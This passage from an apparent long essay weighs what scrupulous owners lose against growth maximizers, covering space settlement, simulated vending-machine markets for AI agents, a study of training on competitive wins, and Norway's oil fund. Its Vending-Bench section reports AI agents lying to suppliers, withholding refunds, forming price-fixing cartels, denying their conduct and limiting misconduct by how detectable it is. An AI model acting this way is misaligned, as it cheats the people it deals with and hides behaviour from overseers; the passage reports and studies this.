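The podcaster Rob Wiblin applied the same reasoning to galaxies, using an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Suppose a civilization in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, attacks one in the Milky Way with lasers. The beam would arrive without warning, but the attackers' information about their targets' positions would be five million years old when it hit. They could hit stars, which move predictably, but not habitats that change course at random. Because light spreads out, keeping the beam as narrow as the Earth over that distance would require a mirror, or a synchronized array of mirrors, millions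 of kilometers across.

Projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but they are slower than light. If the defenders saw the launch of a projectile traveling at 90% of the speed of light, they would have more than 250,000 years to prepare. A small push from a laser would be enough to make it miss its target. An invasion fleet would have to brake before it arrived, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

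Wiblin concluded that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that war will waste few of the universe's resources. This holds only for a civilization that has prepared and spread out, because one that gathers around its stars is an easy target. Greenblatt sees this vulnerability as a major counterargument, since the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge attacks and defenders might have to do without them.

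Other writers disagree about whether settling space is safe. In Nautilus, Phil Torres argued from evolutionary biology and international relations theory that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, called this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warned that taking it seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future.

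Strong defense helps a human-centered owner keep its galaxies, but it also makes a faster rival's gains permanent, so arriving first matters more. In Wiblin's account, a land grab lasting a few million years settles who owns what from then on.

Defending a galaxy would not protect it from vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a sufficiently extreme event could create a bubble of more stable space that would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that it is possible to cause this deliberately. If it is, an owner with very few resources could destroy everyone else's, unless there were effective policing everywhere.

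Vacuum decay would not normally win anyone resources, although a threat to cause it might. Another participant in the discussion suggested an exception, in which one owner wants to use its resources quickly while its rivals want to use theirs slowly. This owner could start the decay in the middle of its own territory, leaving a short-lived outer shell that it could use but that its rivals would hardly find worth fighting over. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible in principle.

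### Pausing to reflect

Human-centered owners may want to think about what a good future is before they start filling galaxies with it. Greenblatt considers a race to launch probes a potentially serious failure of the assumption, because it could favor whoever reflects less. It would also leave less time to set up safeguards against locusts and vacuum decay.

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* gives a more ordinary reason for delay. The obedient AI that defends people on Earth might belong to companies, police forces or armies, and expanding into space might be outside their mandate or lack their leaders' support. A rival that did expand could eventually collect far more energy than is available on Earth. One reader thought the side on Earth would still have the advantage at first, because it could wreck a huge structure in space with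 a cheap projectile.

An owner can avoid much of this loss by launching first and reflecting later. Shulman suggested instructing the probes to obey later orders instead of a fixed plan. This could work because radio signals travel faster than probes. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a probe flying at 99% of the speed of light takes about ten million years longer than a signal to cover a billion light-years. Its owner could think for almost ten million years after launch and still get the orders there before the probe. For Andromeda, the margin would be about 25,000 years.

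Waiting may also do an owner little harm at first. Hanson argued that as long as the economy near Earth is growing or innovating rapidly, later, richer expeditions can overrun colonists who left early. In his 1998 model, colonists at the front launch their seeds only once growth at their oasis has started to slow, at least if the risk per light-year is constant. But once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, nobody behind them can reward or punish them effectively, and it is too late to agree on rules for the frontier.

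Some questions still need an answer before launch. One of Shulman's readers asked whether the probes might be conscious and feel something like starvation whenever they ran out of energy. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. He thought that even if their control programs suffered as much as possible, the good lives later supported by far greater resources would outweigh that suffering.

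### What a world of pure expanders would be like

How much a human-centered owner should give up to stop locusts depends on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it may be less bleak than people commonly fear. The fear is that competition would eliminate consciousness, joy and everything else that doesn't help with expansion, leaving a universe with nothing of value or one full of suffering.

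Locusts would need spaceships and have to outwit one another, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If every mind that can reflect on itself and model the world is conscious, locusts would be too. Some forms of cooperation might survive because they are useful. A locust world might also be more varied than one full of paperclips, because competitors would constantly adopt new strategies, as in an ecosystem. Hanson expected life on the frontier to be as hard as the lives of most wild plants and animals, but thought colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in it.

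Carlsmith's main reason for pessimism is that two things that usually occur together often stop doing so when competition strongly favors only one of them. For example, cooperation may be useful between equals without giving anyone a reason to be kind to the weak. Carlsmith also doubts the hope that whatever works well will be beautiful, and gives missiles as a counterexample. The locusts might not stay intelligent, either. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence could start a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith thought this possible, but expected that a blight would eventually need intelligence if it had serious competitors.

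War would also continue. Carlsmith suggested that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature today, which some find wonderful and others appalling. He thinks that completely unrestrained competition could plausibly be "really, really bad," and that people should therefore not just let it happen.

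## AI agents told to maximize profit in simulated markets

Two owners who both want money might also differ in what they are willing to do to get it. One might refuse to lie to suppliers, cheat customers or fix prices. The theorem about copying assumes that the copier can carry out its rival's policy, but an owner with these scruples won't carry out a policy that requires such acts, even when the policy is obvious. Simulations in which AI agents run businesses provide some early evidence of how much profit an owner gives up by refusing.

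### Running a vending machine for a year

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, built the best-known test of this kind, Vending-Bench 2. An AI agent gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, manages stock, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its instructions are to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance at the end of the year, and that balance alone determines its score. One run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator.

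The research group Epoch AI says that the published score is an average over five runs, and that the second version of the test added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. The highest AI average reported by July 2026 was $11,182, less than a fifth of that. In principle, then, an agent could gain much more by managing the business better than by cheating people out of small sums.

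In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. They know that their competitors are AIs, but not which models, because each agent goes by a human name. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

Balances from single-player runs show how well an agent handles suppliers and customers. Only the Arena has competitors who can take business from an agent that holds back.

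### Ruthless agents and clean ones

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated single-player year with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., said the model was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models. In one run, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then changed its mind and kept the money. According to the fan site Claude World, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy in its review of the year and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars. The agent also got a 40% discount by lying to a supplier that it bought from no one else.

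Opus 4.6 behaved similarly in the Arena. It recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reported that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock.

Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in the Arena without such tactics, while Opus 4.7 again lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) took this account from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who cited Andon Labs. Altman had an interest in the result, but Andon Labs' later tests are consistent with his account.

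Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or power-seeking seen in the model's recent predecessors. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often. In one run, it considered whether collusion might get it into trouble, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that broke the price agreements.

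Claude Fable 5, released in June, partly returned to the earlier behavior. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also made up a cheaper distributor to use in a negotiation. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 finished last of the three.

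In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in ten such comparisons. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs found that Fable 5 tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8.

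Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July. Opus 5 set the single-player record of $11,182, but it came second in an Arena round on July 24 with about $7,000. Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made about $3,200.

Some reports mix up the two results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the $11,182 to a year of competitive operation, and a headline that TechFeed passed on says Opus 5 colluded to win. Opus 5 set its record in runs with no rival agents. TechRepublic also describes invented supplier bids, broken agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

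| Model | Single-player balance | Arena results | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Organized a cartel of all four agents | Lies, withheld refunds, price-fixing |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lost to GPT-5.5, beat Opus 4.8 | Lies, withheld refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | – | Beat Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Refused to fix prices |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, beat Fable 5 | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
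| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Lies to suppliers, started cartels |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Second, about $7,000 | Invented bids, broken agreements |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | First, about $7,400 | Proposed a price floor and broke it |

The two highest single-player balances belong to models that lied to suppliers. The Arena results are more mixed. GPT-5.5 beat three Claude models while refusing to collude, and Opus 4.8 beat a successor that misbehaved more. These results show that a fairly well-behaved agent can beat ruthless ones in a market where nobody forces the others to behave, but because the models also differ in skill, we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 would have earned more by cheating.

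### What a broken price agreement is worth

How much profit an agent gives up by keeping a scruple depends on the scruple. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted TechCrunch's account of how Sol treated its competitors in July. All the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and as soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 300 customers come each day, all buy the cheapest drink, and they divide evenly among sellers who charge the same price. If all three agents keep to $2.15, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each and makes $65 a day. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 bottles and makes $192, while the others make nothing.

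An agent that keeps its promises therefore loses badly on the first day. On the second day it can also charge $2.14, since its competitor has already broken the agreement, and the two are then equal except for the first day's profit. Like the imitators that Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper studied, it can limit its losses by responding to its rival's last move. This works only if the agent can survive the first day's loss.

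An agent that refuses to join a cartel may lose nothing. If its competitors hold the price at $2.15, it can charge $2.14 and take the whole market without breaking any promise. GPT-5.5's refusals may have been profitable for this reason, whatever caused them. If the refusal breaks up the cartel, all the sellers earn less, but the one that refused doesn't fall behind the others.

Lying to suppliers and withholding refunds are different. An agent's honesty doesn't directly help its competitors, but if they lie successfully and it doesn't, they pay less for stock and keep more of their revenue. Withholding refunds saved Opus 4.6 hundreds of dollars, between a few percent and a tenth of its final balance of about $8,000. Cheaper stock can matter more. An agent that sells a drink for $2.15 makes 65 cents if it paid $1.50 for the drink and $1.40 if it paid 75 cents.

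### Why Opus 4.8 earned less

Opus 4.8 had a lower average balance than Opus 4.7, though the difference may not directly measure how much money honesty costs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives results for two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At the "Max" setting, the average balance fell from $10,937 to $2,992 (73%). At "High", it fell from $7,971 to $5,787 (27%).

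Honesty can't explain why the loss was so much larger at Max. Andon Labs suggests that the model ran out of memory. At Max, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max. Its working memory therefore filled up more than twice as often, and each time it had to replace its record of events with a summary, presumably losing useful details.

Several other mistakes Andon Labs lists have nothing to do with refusing to deceive anyone. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept that price even after sales stopped. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a spatial reasoning test that involves no one to deceive.

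Opus 4.8 was also easy to cheat. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". An honest agent could avoid this loss completely, because it can refuse to lie without believing other people's lies.

The negotiation results are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7, which was willing to lie to suppliers, talked them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Its advantage may have come partly from false claims about other offers and partly from patience or better arguments, and Andon Labs has not separated these effects. Honesty is more likely to have cost Opus 4.8 money in negotiation than anywhere else.

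Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but found that this training also made the model less honest. It therefore left the training out for Opus 4.8, which then fell for more scams and struck worse bargains. A post on X that Backlist collected also lists weakness against hostile agents among Opus 4.8's failures.

So the loss came mostly from a lack of competence, but the model lacked it because Anthropic wanted a more honest model and could not yet train for competence without also encouraging dishonesty. This resembles Hubinger's worry about an AI that serves some goals better than others. A developer that doesn't mind dishonesty can use the existing training, but one that does mind has to invent better training or sell an agent that suppliers can fool.

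Nothing suggests that the handicap must be permanent. GPT-5.5 bargained well enough to win without Opus 4.7's tactics, and Anthropic said in May that it was working on training to make the model better at business while keeping it ethical. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, raises the more general question of which other skills make models less honest, and whether users will accept models without those skills.

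### The scruples of the model and the scruples of its owner

The owner in Vending-Bench has no scruples and tells the AI to do whatever it takes to maximize profit. An AI that faithfully followed this instruction would lie whenever lying was profitable, so an agent that holds back is following its developer's standards or trying to avoid being caught. The test therefore shows what happens to an owner whose AI is more scrupulous than they are. Human-centered owners are more likely to have an AI that is less scrupulous than they are.

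A direct test of how an owner's scruples affect profit would give the same model two sets of instructions. Half the agents would be told only to maximize profit, and the other half would also be told not to deceive anyone or fix prices. The difference between their average balances would be the cost of that rule for that model in that market. Some readers who discussed the April results online wanted such a comparison. Others thought the existing test was fair, because Anthropic intends Claude to have its own ethical standards and not simply follow instructions. A third view was that an honest model may still play games of deception, such as Diplomacy, in which everyone has agreed to the rules.

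That last point matters because the agents often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a cartel. A model that acts this way might be more honest with real customers, or it might find another way to justify dishonesty.

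Andon Labs also noticed a change in the reasons the models gave for behaving well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined to collude because "ethics and integrity" mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 usually declined because collusion was risky and probably against the rules.

An owner who relies on the threat of punishment to control a model needs to know how it will behave when there is no sign that anyone is watching. Fable 5 lied and colluded, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it does.

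A developer's assessment of a model may not tell an owner whether it will be honest when competing for money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit, which covers many kinds of behavior. Within weeks, reports from the vending tests described invented bids and unpaid refunds. Both can be true, because the audit averages over many situations and a year of competing for money is only one of them. But a scrupulous owner who wanted an honest agent would have had to write explicit rules and check the agent's emails, an expense that an owner who only maximized growth could avoid.

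### Training agents to win

Vending-Bench compares finished models, but competition can also change the models themselves if developers keep training them on whatever wins. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). Moloch is a god of child sacrifice whose name has become shorthand for competition that makes people give up what they value.

El and Zou set two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete in selling products, winning votes and attracting attention on social media. The models wrote messages, and a simulated audience, played by another language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the models on the messages that the audience preferred, and in one variant on the audience's reasons as well. Finally, they checked how often the new messages contained false or harmful content. The study's headline figures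 are these:

| Contest | Gain from training | Change in what the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior |

The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to be truthful. An owner who tells an agent to be truthful but keeps rewarding whatever sells best may end up with a deceptive agent without having chosen one.

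The gains are only a rough measure of how much a seller would lose by being honest. Training may also have taught the models to write more clearly or to pick out a product's most attractive features, which an honest seller could do too. If so, a seller who trained only on truthful messages would lose only part of the 6.3% gain.

A small handicap that looks harmless in a one-year test can become serious in a long contest if the winner reinvests the proceeds. Suppose an honest owner earns 10% a year and a dishonest rival with the same starting capital earns 6.3% more than that, or 10.63%. The rival will be about a third richer after 50 years and about 77% richer after a century. This is only an illustration, because higher sales don't translate directly into higher returns and customers might learn to distrust the rival.

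Owners can produce a similar effect without any training by choosing the agent that earns the most. Owners who looked only at the single-player results would have preferred Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and later moved to Opus 5. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both lied to suppliers. Owners who judged by the Arena in the spring would have chosen GPT-5.5. Which behavior competition selects for depends on what the market rewards, and people can change those rewards.

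### Making honesty pay

If honesty earns more than cheating, a growth maximizer will copy the human-centered owner and be honest too. The human-centered owner's scruples are then no longer a disadvantage.

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis of penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A cheat who cares only about money compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. An agent that withholds a $3.50 refund will stop once the penalty exceeds $35 if it has a 10% chance of being caught, or $350 if the chance is 1%.

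Repeat business can have the same effect without a court. If a seller makes a 65-cent profit on the one drink a regular customer buys each week, losing that customer for six weeks costs more than the $3.50 refund. A score based on the bank balance at the end of one year leaves out both legal penalties and whatever a bad reputation would cost in the second year. In the United States, price-fixing can bring a company a fine of $100 million and an individual up to ten years in prison, so an owner whose agents ran Opus 4.6's cartel in a real market would risk far more than a vending machine's profits.

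These protections are weaker where cheating is hard to see. A customer knows whether a refund has arrived, but a supplier can't easily find out whether a rival's lower offer exists. Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages that a regulator could use as evidence. If Andon Labs' guess about Fable 5 is right, capable agents will stop committing the offenses that people can detect and continue the others. Honesty would then still reduce the scrupulous owner's profit, but only in the part of the market that enforcement doesn't reach.

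The Arena lets agents report unfair behavior to the management, but where no authority exists, competitors have to use their own resources to punish cheats. Honest agents that leave the punishing to others get the same benefit without using any resources, so selection might remove the punishers first and then the honest agents they were protecting.

People do punish others at their own expense. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students in groups of four each decide how much money to put into a shared project. In some rounds, students could pay to fine other members of their group, and each unit they spent took three units from the person they fined. Many students paid, even though the groups changed every round and they could not profit later from getting a free rider to contribute more. Contributions rose when fines were possible and fell when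 they were not.

Punishers survive selection more easily when cheats are rare, because they pay only when there is someone to punish. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson modeled this in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). If punishing one cheat costs $10 and an agent meets 100 others in a year, it spends $500 when half of them cheat and $10 when only one does. Once cheats are rare, punishers do almost as well as honest agents that never punish. In the model, competition between groups can make up the small difference, because groups with punishers cooperate more and tend to replace groups without them.

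Markets might work similarly if traders move to places where they can trust one another, though AI agents can change their behavior much faster than the populations in the model. Either way, honest owners would spend much less to maintain enforcement in a market where cheating is still rare than to introduce it in one where most agents already cheat.

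## Norway's oil fund: excluding companies and spending returns

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, invests the state's income from oil and gas. At the end of 2025 it held 21,268 billion kroner, or about $2.1 trillion, making it the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. It has kept to ethical limits for two decades, and its managers publish an estimate of what those limits cost.

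Norway accepts two handicaps that a growth maximizer would avoid. It refuses to own certain companies, and it spends part of the fund's returns on pensions and other public services. The spending is a far larger handicap than the exclusions.

### Who excludes companies, and why

The finance ministry writes the fund's ethical guidelines, and Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude, and the bank's executive board decided. For coal companies, the recommendations came from Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the bank that runs the fund.

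The fund excludes some companies for what they produce and others for how they behave, for example for causing severe environmental damage. *Hvor ansvarlig er Oljefondet*, a short report from ForUM, a network of Norwegian campaign groups, lists tobacco, cannabis, coal and certain types of weapons among the excluded products.

Some rules leave much more to judgment than others. The coal rule covers companies that mine more than 20 million tonnes a year or have more than 10,000 megawatts of coal power, and the bank has used it to exclude over 70 companies. A rule against "unacceptably high" greenhouse gas emissions has no such threshold. According to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026), only four companies, all Canadian, have been excluded under it.

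### What the exclusions have cost

The managers estimate the cost of the exclusions by comparing the fund's equity index, the standard share portfolio that the ministry sets, with a version that keeps the companies excluded on ethical grounds. In February 2026, Norges Bank Investment Management reported that the exclusions had lowered the index's total return since 2006 by 2.42 percentage points, or 0.03 points a year.

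That figure combines a loss of 3.51 points from excluding companies for their products with a gain of 1.10 points from excluding companies for their conduct. The loss arose mostly because weapons manufacturers did well, and partly because tobacco companies did. The largest part of the gain came from excluding companies that had caused severe environmental damage.

Shares make up about 70% of the fund, so losing 0.03 percentage points a year on shares because of the exclusions now costs roughly 4.5 billion kroner, or about 0.02% of the whole fund. The fund pays more than that, 0.038%, for management. In 2025, the bank's investment choices left the fund 0.28 percentage points behind its index, a much bigger loss than the yearly cost of the exclusions.

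The bank also sells its shares in a company when it thinks pollution, corruption or abuse of workers makes the company a bad investment. It has made 633 such decisions since 2012, and they have raised the return on its shares by about 0.01 percentage points a year. A growth maximizer would want to make the same sales, so they don't count as a cost or benefit of ethical limits.

### Other estimates of the price of restrictions

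Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, found a much larger effect in American companies that sell alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Between 1965 and 2006, these "sin" stocks returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable stocks, or around 3 points a year. Hong and Kacperczyk attribute this to pension funds and similar institutions avoiding the stocks, which lowers the share price and gives those who do buy more profit for each dollar. If they are right, a growth maximizer gains when other investors avoid these stocks on principle, and gains more as more investors do so.

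The two estimates are compatible. If sin stocks make up 2% of the market and return 3 percentage points a year more than other stocks, an investor who avoids them earns only 0.06 points a year less on the whole portfolio.

In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi disputed this explanation. Sin companies tend to be very profitable and to expand cautiously, and both traits go with high returns in other industries too. Using American data from the 1960s onward, Blitz and Fabozzi found that the extra return disappears after adjusting for these traits. If this is right, an ethical investor can buy other companies with the same traits and lose little or nothing.

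Investors give up much more when they want their money to do good as well as avoid harm. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda compared 159 venture capital funds that had a social or environmental aim with about 4,500 that did not. The impact funds' annual returns were 4.7 percentage points lower. The economists estimated from investors' choices among funds that these investors had knowingly accepted a loss of 2.5 to 3.7 points. An impact fund has to apply its social or environmental aim to every investment, while an exclusion list removes only a small part of a very wide market.

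Small differences in the yearly cost make a large difference over a century. If an owner earns c percentage points a year less than an equally rich rival and both reinvest everything, the owner has about e^(−cT/100) of the rival's wealth after T years. After a hundred years, that is about 97% at the oil fund's 0.03 points, 90% at 0.1 points and 14% at 2 points. An owner who kept a whole fortune in impact funds, at 4.7 points a year, would have less than 1%.

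So a human-centered owner could follow Norway's exclusion list for a very long time without falling far behind, provided the list costs no more than it has so far.

### Suspending the rules when they became expensive

In 2025 the rules could have cost the fund much more. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reported that the fund could have been forced to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies because of their links with Israel's war in Gaza. On November 4, parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the rules while the government rewrote them. European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reports that the aim was to keep the fund a "broad, global index fund". The Labour government needed conservative votes to pass the measure.

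Three days later the finance ministry issued temporary guidelines that allow Norges Bank to reverse old exclusions but not make new ones. The Council on Ethics still monitors companies and tells the bank which ones it might try to influence as a shareholder.

Excluding one large company can greatly change the total cost of exclusions. Suppose a company makes up 4% of the index and returns 5 points a year more than the rest. Excluding it would cost 0.2 points a year, about seven times as much as all the exclusions since 2006 put together. Excluding a large company that did badly would raise returns instead, but the owner can't know in advance how a company will do.

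The estimate of 0.03 points covers only the exclusions that Norway actually made. If an owner drops its limits when they become expensive, the limits it keeps will have cost little. Norway's record is therefore evidence about the cost of flexible limits, and a commitment kept at any price could cost far more.

Besides money, another reason for the suspension is the Norwegian government's worry that other countries may see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy and react against it. That danger grows with the fund's size, so a smaller ethical investor might have been able to sell the same shares without anyone noticing.

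On October 15, 2026, a committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of Norges Bank, proposed new rules. The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but would no longer make recommendations. Norges Bank would decide what to do about each company, and would normally try to change its behavior before excluding it. Tveitdal adds that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, because the committee believes extensive exclusions could weaken long-term returns.

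The committee would also let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes an exception for companies in Norway's allies that are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, namely the United States, Britain and France. Weapons account for most of what the exclusions have cost, so the exception would probably reduce that cost. But the argument for it is mainly about defense. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, who used to lead NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund can't invest in the companies that make them credible.

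A Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy". Only the right-wing Progress Party clearly welcomed it, Norway's News in English reported in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Labour needs the support of the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both parties oppose the change. The government planned to consult the public before making its own proposal, and the temporary guidelines apply until a new framework replaces them.

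Voters may be more willing than their government to accept lower returns. Norsk Folkehjelp's *Appell oljefondsmelding Til hvilken pris*, a speech from an aid organization that campaigns for stricter rules, cites a poll in which 73% of Norwegians would accept slightly lower returns if this helped to avoid human rights abuses. A loss of 0.03 points a year could easily count as slight, but it is less clear that the loss from excluding the largest technology companies would.

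### Spending 3% a year

The public also depends on the fund's income. The government expects it to pay for about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Tollersrud (2026) asked whether the welfare state now needs the returns so much that Norway can't afford high ethical standards.

Norway's fiscal rule ties this spending, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government puts at 3% a year. The government should spend well below 3% in a normal year so that it can spend more in a recession. The fund has earned more than the rule assumes, returning 4.3% a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. For now, the state's oil and gas income more than covers what the government takes out, so the fund received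 a net 327 billion kroner in 2025.

Without new oil money, a fund that earned 3% and spent 3% would keep its purchasing power forever, which is a sensible aim for a country that wants to pay pensions to every generation. But a rival who started with the same amount, earned the same return and spent nothing would be about 19 times richer after a century. Spending 3% a year slows the fund's growth about a hundred times as much as excluding companies does.

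### Whether the spender loses once or every year

Christiano's list of possible failures includes this problem under "other preferences". If the 99% majority in his example devotes only a tenth of its resources to the long-run future, it puts in 9.9 units against the rival's 1. The rival then gets about 9% of the influence over the future (1/10.9), although it started with 1% of the resources.

Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage. He suggested counting only people's preferences about the long run, and expecting those to compete as well as anyone else's. He also thought a majority might win back some of the loss by taxing those who save. He saw people's present needs as mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources.

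Dai called this "too glib" because people who thought carefully about their values might wish they had given the long run much more weight. Even a one-time loss could then deprive them of much of the universe's potential value to them, and Dai was not sure it would happen only once. Christiano replied that he too worried about people who don't understand or care about the distant future, and about AI giving them new ways to ruin it.

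How the owner spends determines whether the loss repeats. The table compares two cases in which the human majority starts with 99% of the wealth. In the first, it immediately sets aside nine tenths of its wealth for present needs and reinvests the rest, never spending any of it. In the second, it spends 3% of its wealth every year. In both, the rival reinvests everything and all investments earn the same return.

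| Years | Rival's share if the majority sets aside nine tenths once | Rival's share if the majority spends 3% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 9% | 4% |
| 100 | 9% | 18% |
| 150 | 9% | 49% |
| 200 | 9% | 82% |

The owner that spends every year looks better off for about 75 years, then falls behind. After 200 years, a rival that started with 1% of the world's wealth holds more than 80% of the wealth still invested.

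Christiano's one-time loss therefore requires a limit on the total that the owner will ever spend on the present. A fixed yearly sum can meet this condition. At a 3% return, an owner who spends a fixed 0.3% of its original wealth each year ends up with only a tenth less than if it had spent nothing, because the returns on a tenth of the original wealth cover the spending forever. If the spending grows with the wealth, the owner falls further behind owners who only maximize growth every year. Norway's rule lets spending grow with the fund, and the government has spent more as the fund has grown.

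The owner must also stick to the plan. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that people's preferences may not be consistent over time. Someone who keeps putting off saving until next year takes the "one-time" loss again each year.

Taxing savers would help only if the majority could tax its rival. A world government might be able to, but Norway can't tax a foreign fund that reinvests everything. Norway's pensioners may not mind, because a fund that keeps its purchasing power pays the same pensions however rich other investors become. They would lose only if a richer investor used its wealth against them, for instance by outbidding Norway for something scarce that the country needed.

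## An AI developer that limits itself while its rivals do not

Norway's oil fund can fall behind other investors and still help pay for the country's public services. A company developing advanced AI may not be able to fall behind and still achieve its goals if the first to build a powerful enough system gains a lasting lead. Its rivals can try to build that system sooner by skipping precautions, which an owner who cares what happens to people will be less willing to do.

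### A button that might ruin both sides

Wei Dai's button game shows how an owner can lose a contest by caring about more than winning. Two owners, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. A values its own win at 3, B's win at 2, and ruin, in which both lose, at 0. B values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0.

A moves first. It can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both owners. It can also pass, or surrender and let B win. If A passes, B gets the same options. If B passes too, each has a 50% chance of winning.

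The game is easiest to solve backward:

1. If A has passed, B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so B presses.
2. A can foresee this. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

B wins for certain without anyone pressing the button. Now suppose that A values B's win at 0 instead of 2. Passing and surrendering are then worth nothing to A, while pressing is still worth 1.8, so A presses and has a 60% chance of winning. In the first case, A gives up that chance because it cares what happens if it loses.

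A could have copied the reckless strategy but preferred not to, because the total isn't constant and ruin destroys value for both. The result changes if the owners' values or the order of moves change:

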